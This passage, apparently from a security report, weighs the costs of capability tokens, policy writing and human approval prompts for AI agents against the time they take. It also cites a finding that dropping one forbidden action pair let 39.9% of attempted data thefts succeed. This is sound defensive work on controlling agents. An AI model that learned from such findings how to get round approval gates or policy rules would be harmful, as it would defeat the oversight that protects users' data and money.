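Creating and checking tokens takes almost no time. In 10,000 repetitions, AgentCap took a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify it, and 151.4 to verify a chain with three levels of delegation. These figures exclude network delays and time spent waiting for human approval. Model calls are much slower. Kodathala's models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds per call, so 200 calls take about 4 to 42 minutes with or without tokens.

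The other costs are harder to measure because they fall on people.

To write a policy for AgentDojo's banking tasks, which have 13 tools, Muruaga had to define six types of action, five forbidden pairs of actions and three longer forbidden sequences. A seventh type would add six more pairs to consider. When Muruaga removed just one forbidden pair from the rules for InjecAgent, the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded rose from 0% to 39.9%.

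**Blocked legitimate calls.** In the same study, the task completion rate of agents under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Asking a person for approval therefore recovered less than half of the lost work, and recovering the rest would need better rules.

Fewer prompts don't always save time. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules in advance answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but their total time didn't fall reliably. If people approve 97% of prompts, as Anthropic reports, and spend 33.2 seconds on each, as Hossain and colleagues measured for their clearest screen, they spend about 18 minutes reading prompts for every one they refuse.

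Here is a budget for a task with 200 calls. The time for tokens comes from AgentCap, and the time per prompt comes from Hossain and colleagues. The other values are assumptions, which builders should replace with their own figures.

| Cost | Assumption | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing and checking tokens | 146.8 microseconds a call | 0.03 seconds |
| Network | 40 milliseconds a call | 8 seconds |
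| Prompts | 10 prompts, 33.2 seconds each | 5.5 minutes |
| Policy upkeep | Two hours a month, shared among 20 tasks | 6 minutes |
| Blocked legitimate calls | 1% of calls, ten minutes each to sort out | 20 minutes |

The total is about 32 minutes, and the two wrongly blocked calls account for nearly two-thirds of it. One prompt takes as long as issuing and checking tokens for 226,000 calls.

The ranking depends on the assumptions about people. If the gate wrongly blocked one call in a thousand, the time lost to wrong blocks would fall to 2 minutes, and upkeep and prompts would take the most time. If the user had to approve every call, the prompts alone would take 54 minutes, even if each took only the 16.3 seconds of a conventional prompt. The time for the tokens doesn't matter under any plausible assumption.

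Some changes that save time also reduce safety. Replacing the clear screen with the conventional prompt would save less than 3 minutes per task, but people in Hossain and colleagues' study approved more than twice as many unsafe requests with the conventional prompt. Fixing the rule that blocks a first payment to a newly approved supplier saves ten minutes each time the rule would have applied, and the only extra payments it allows are ones the user wanted.
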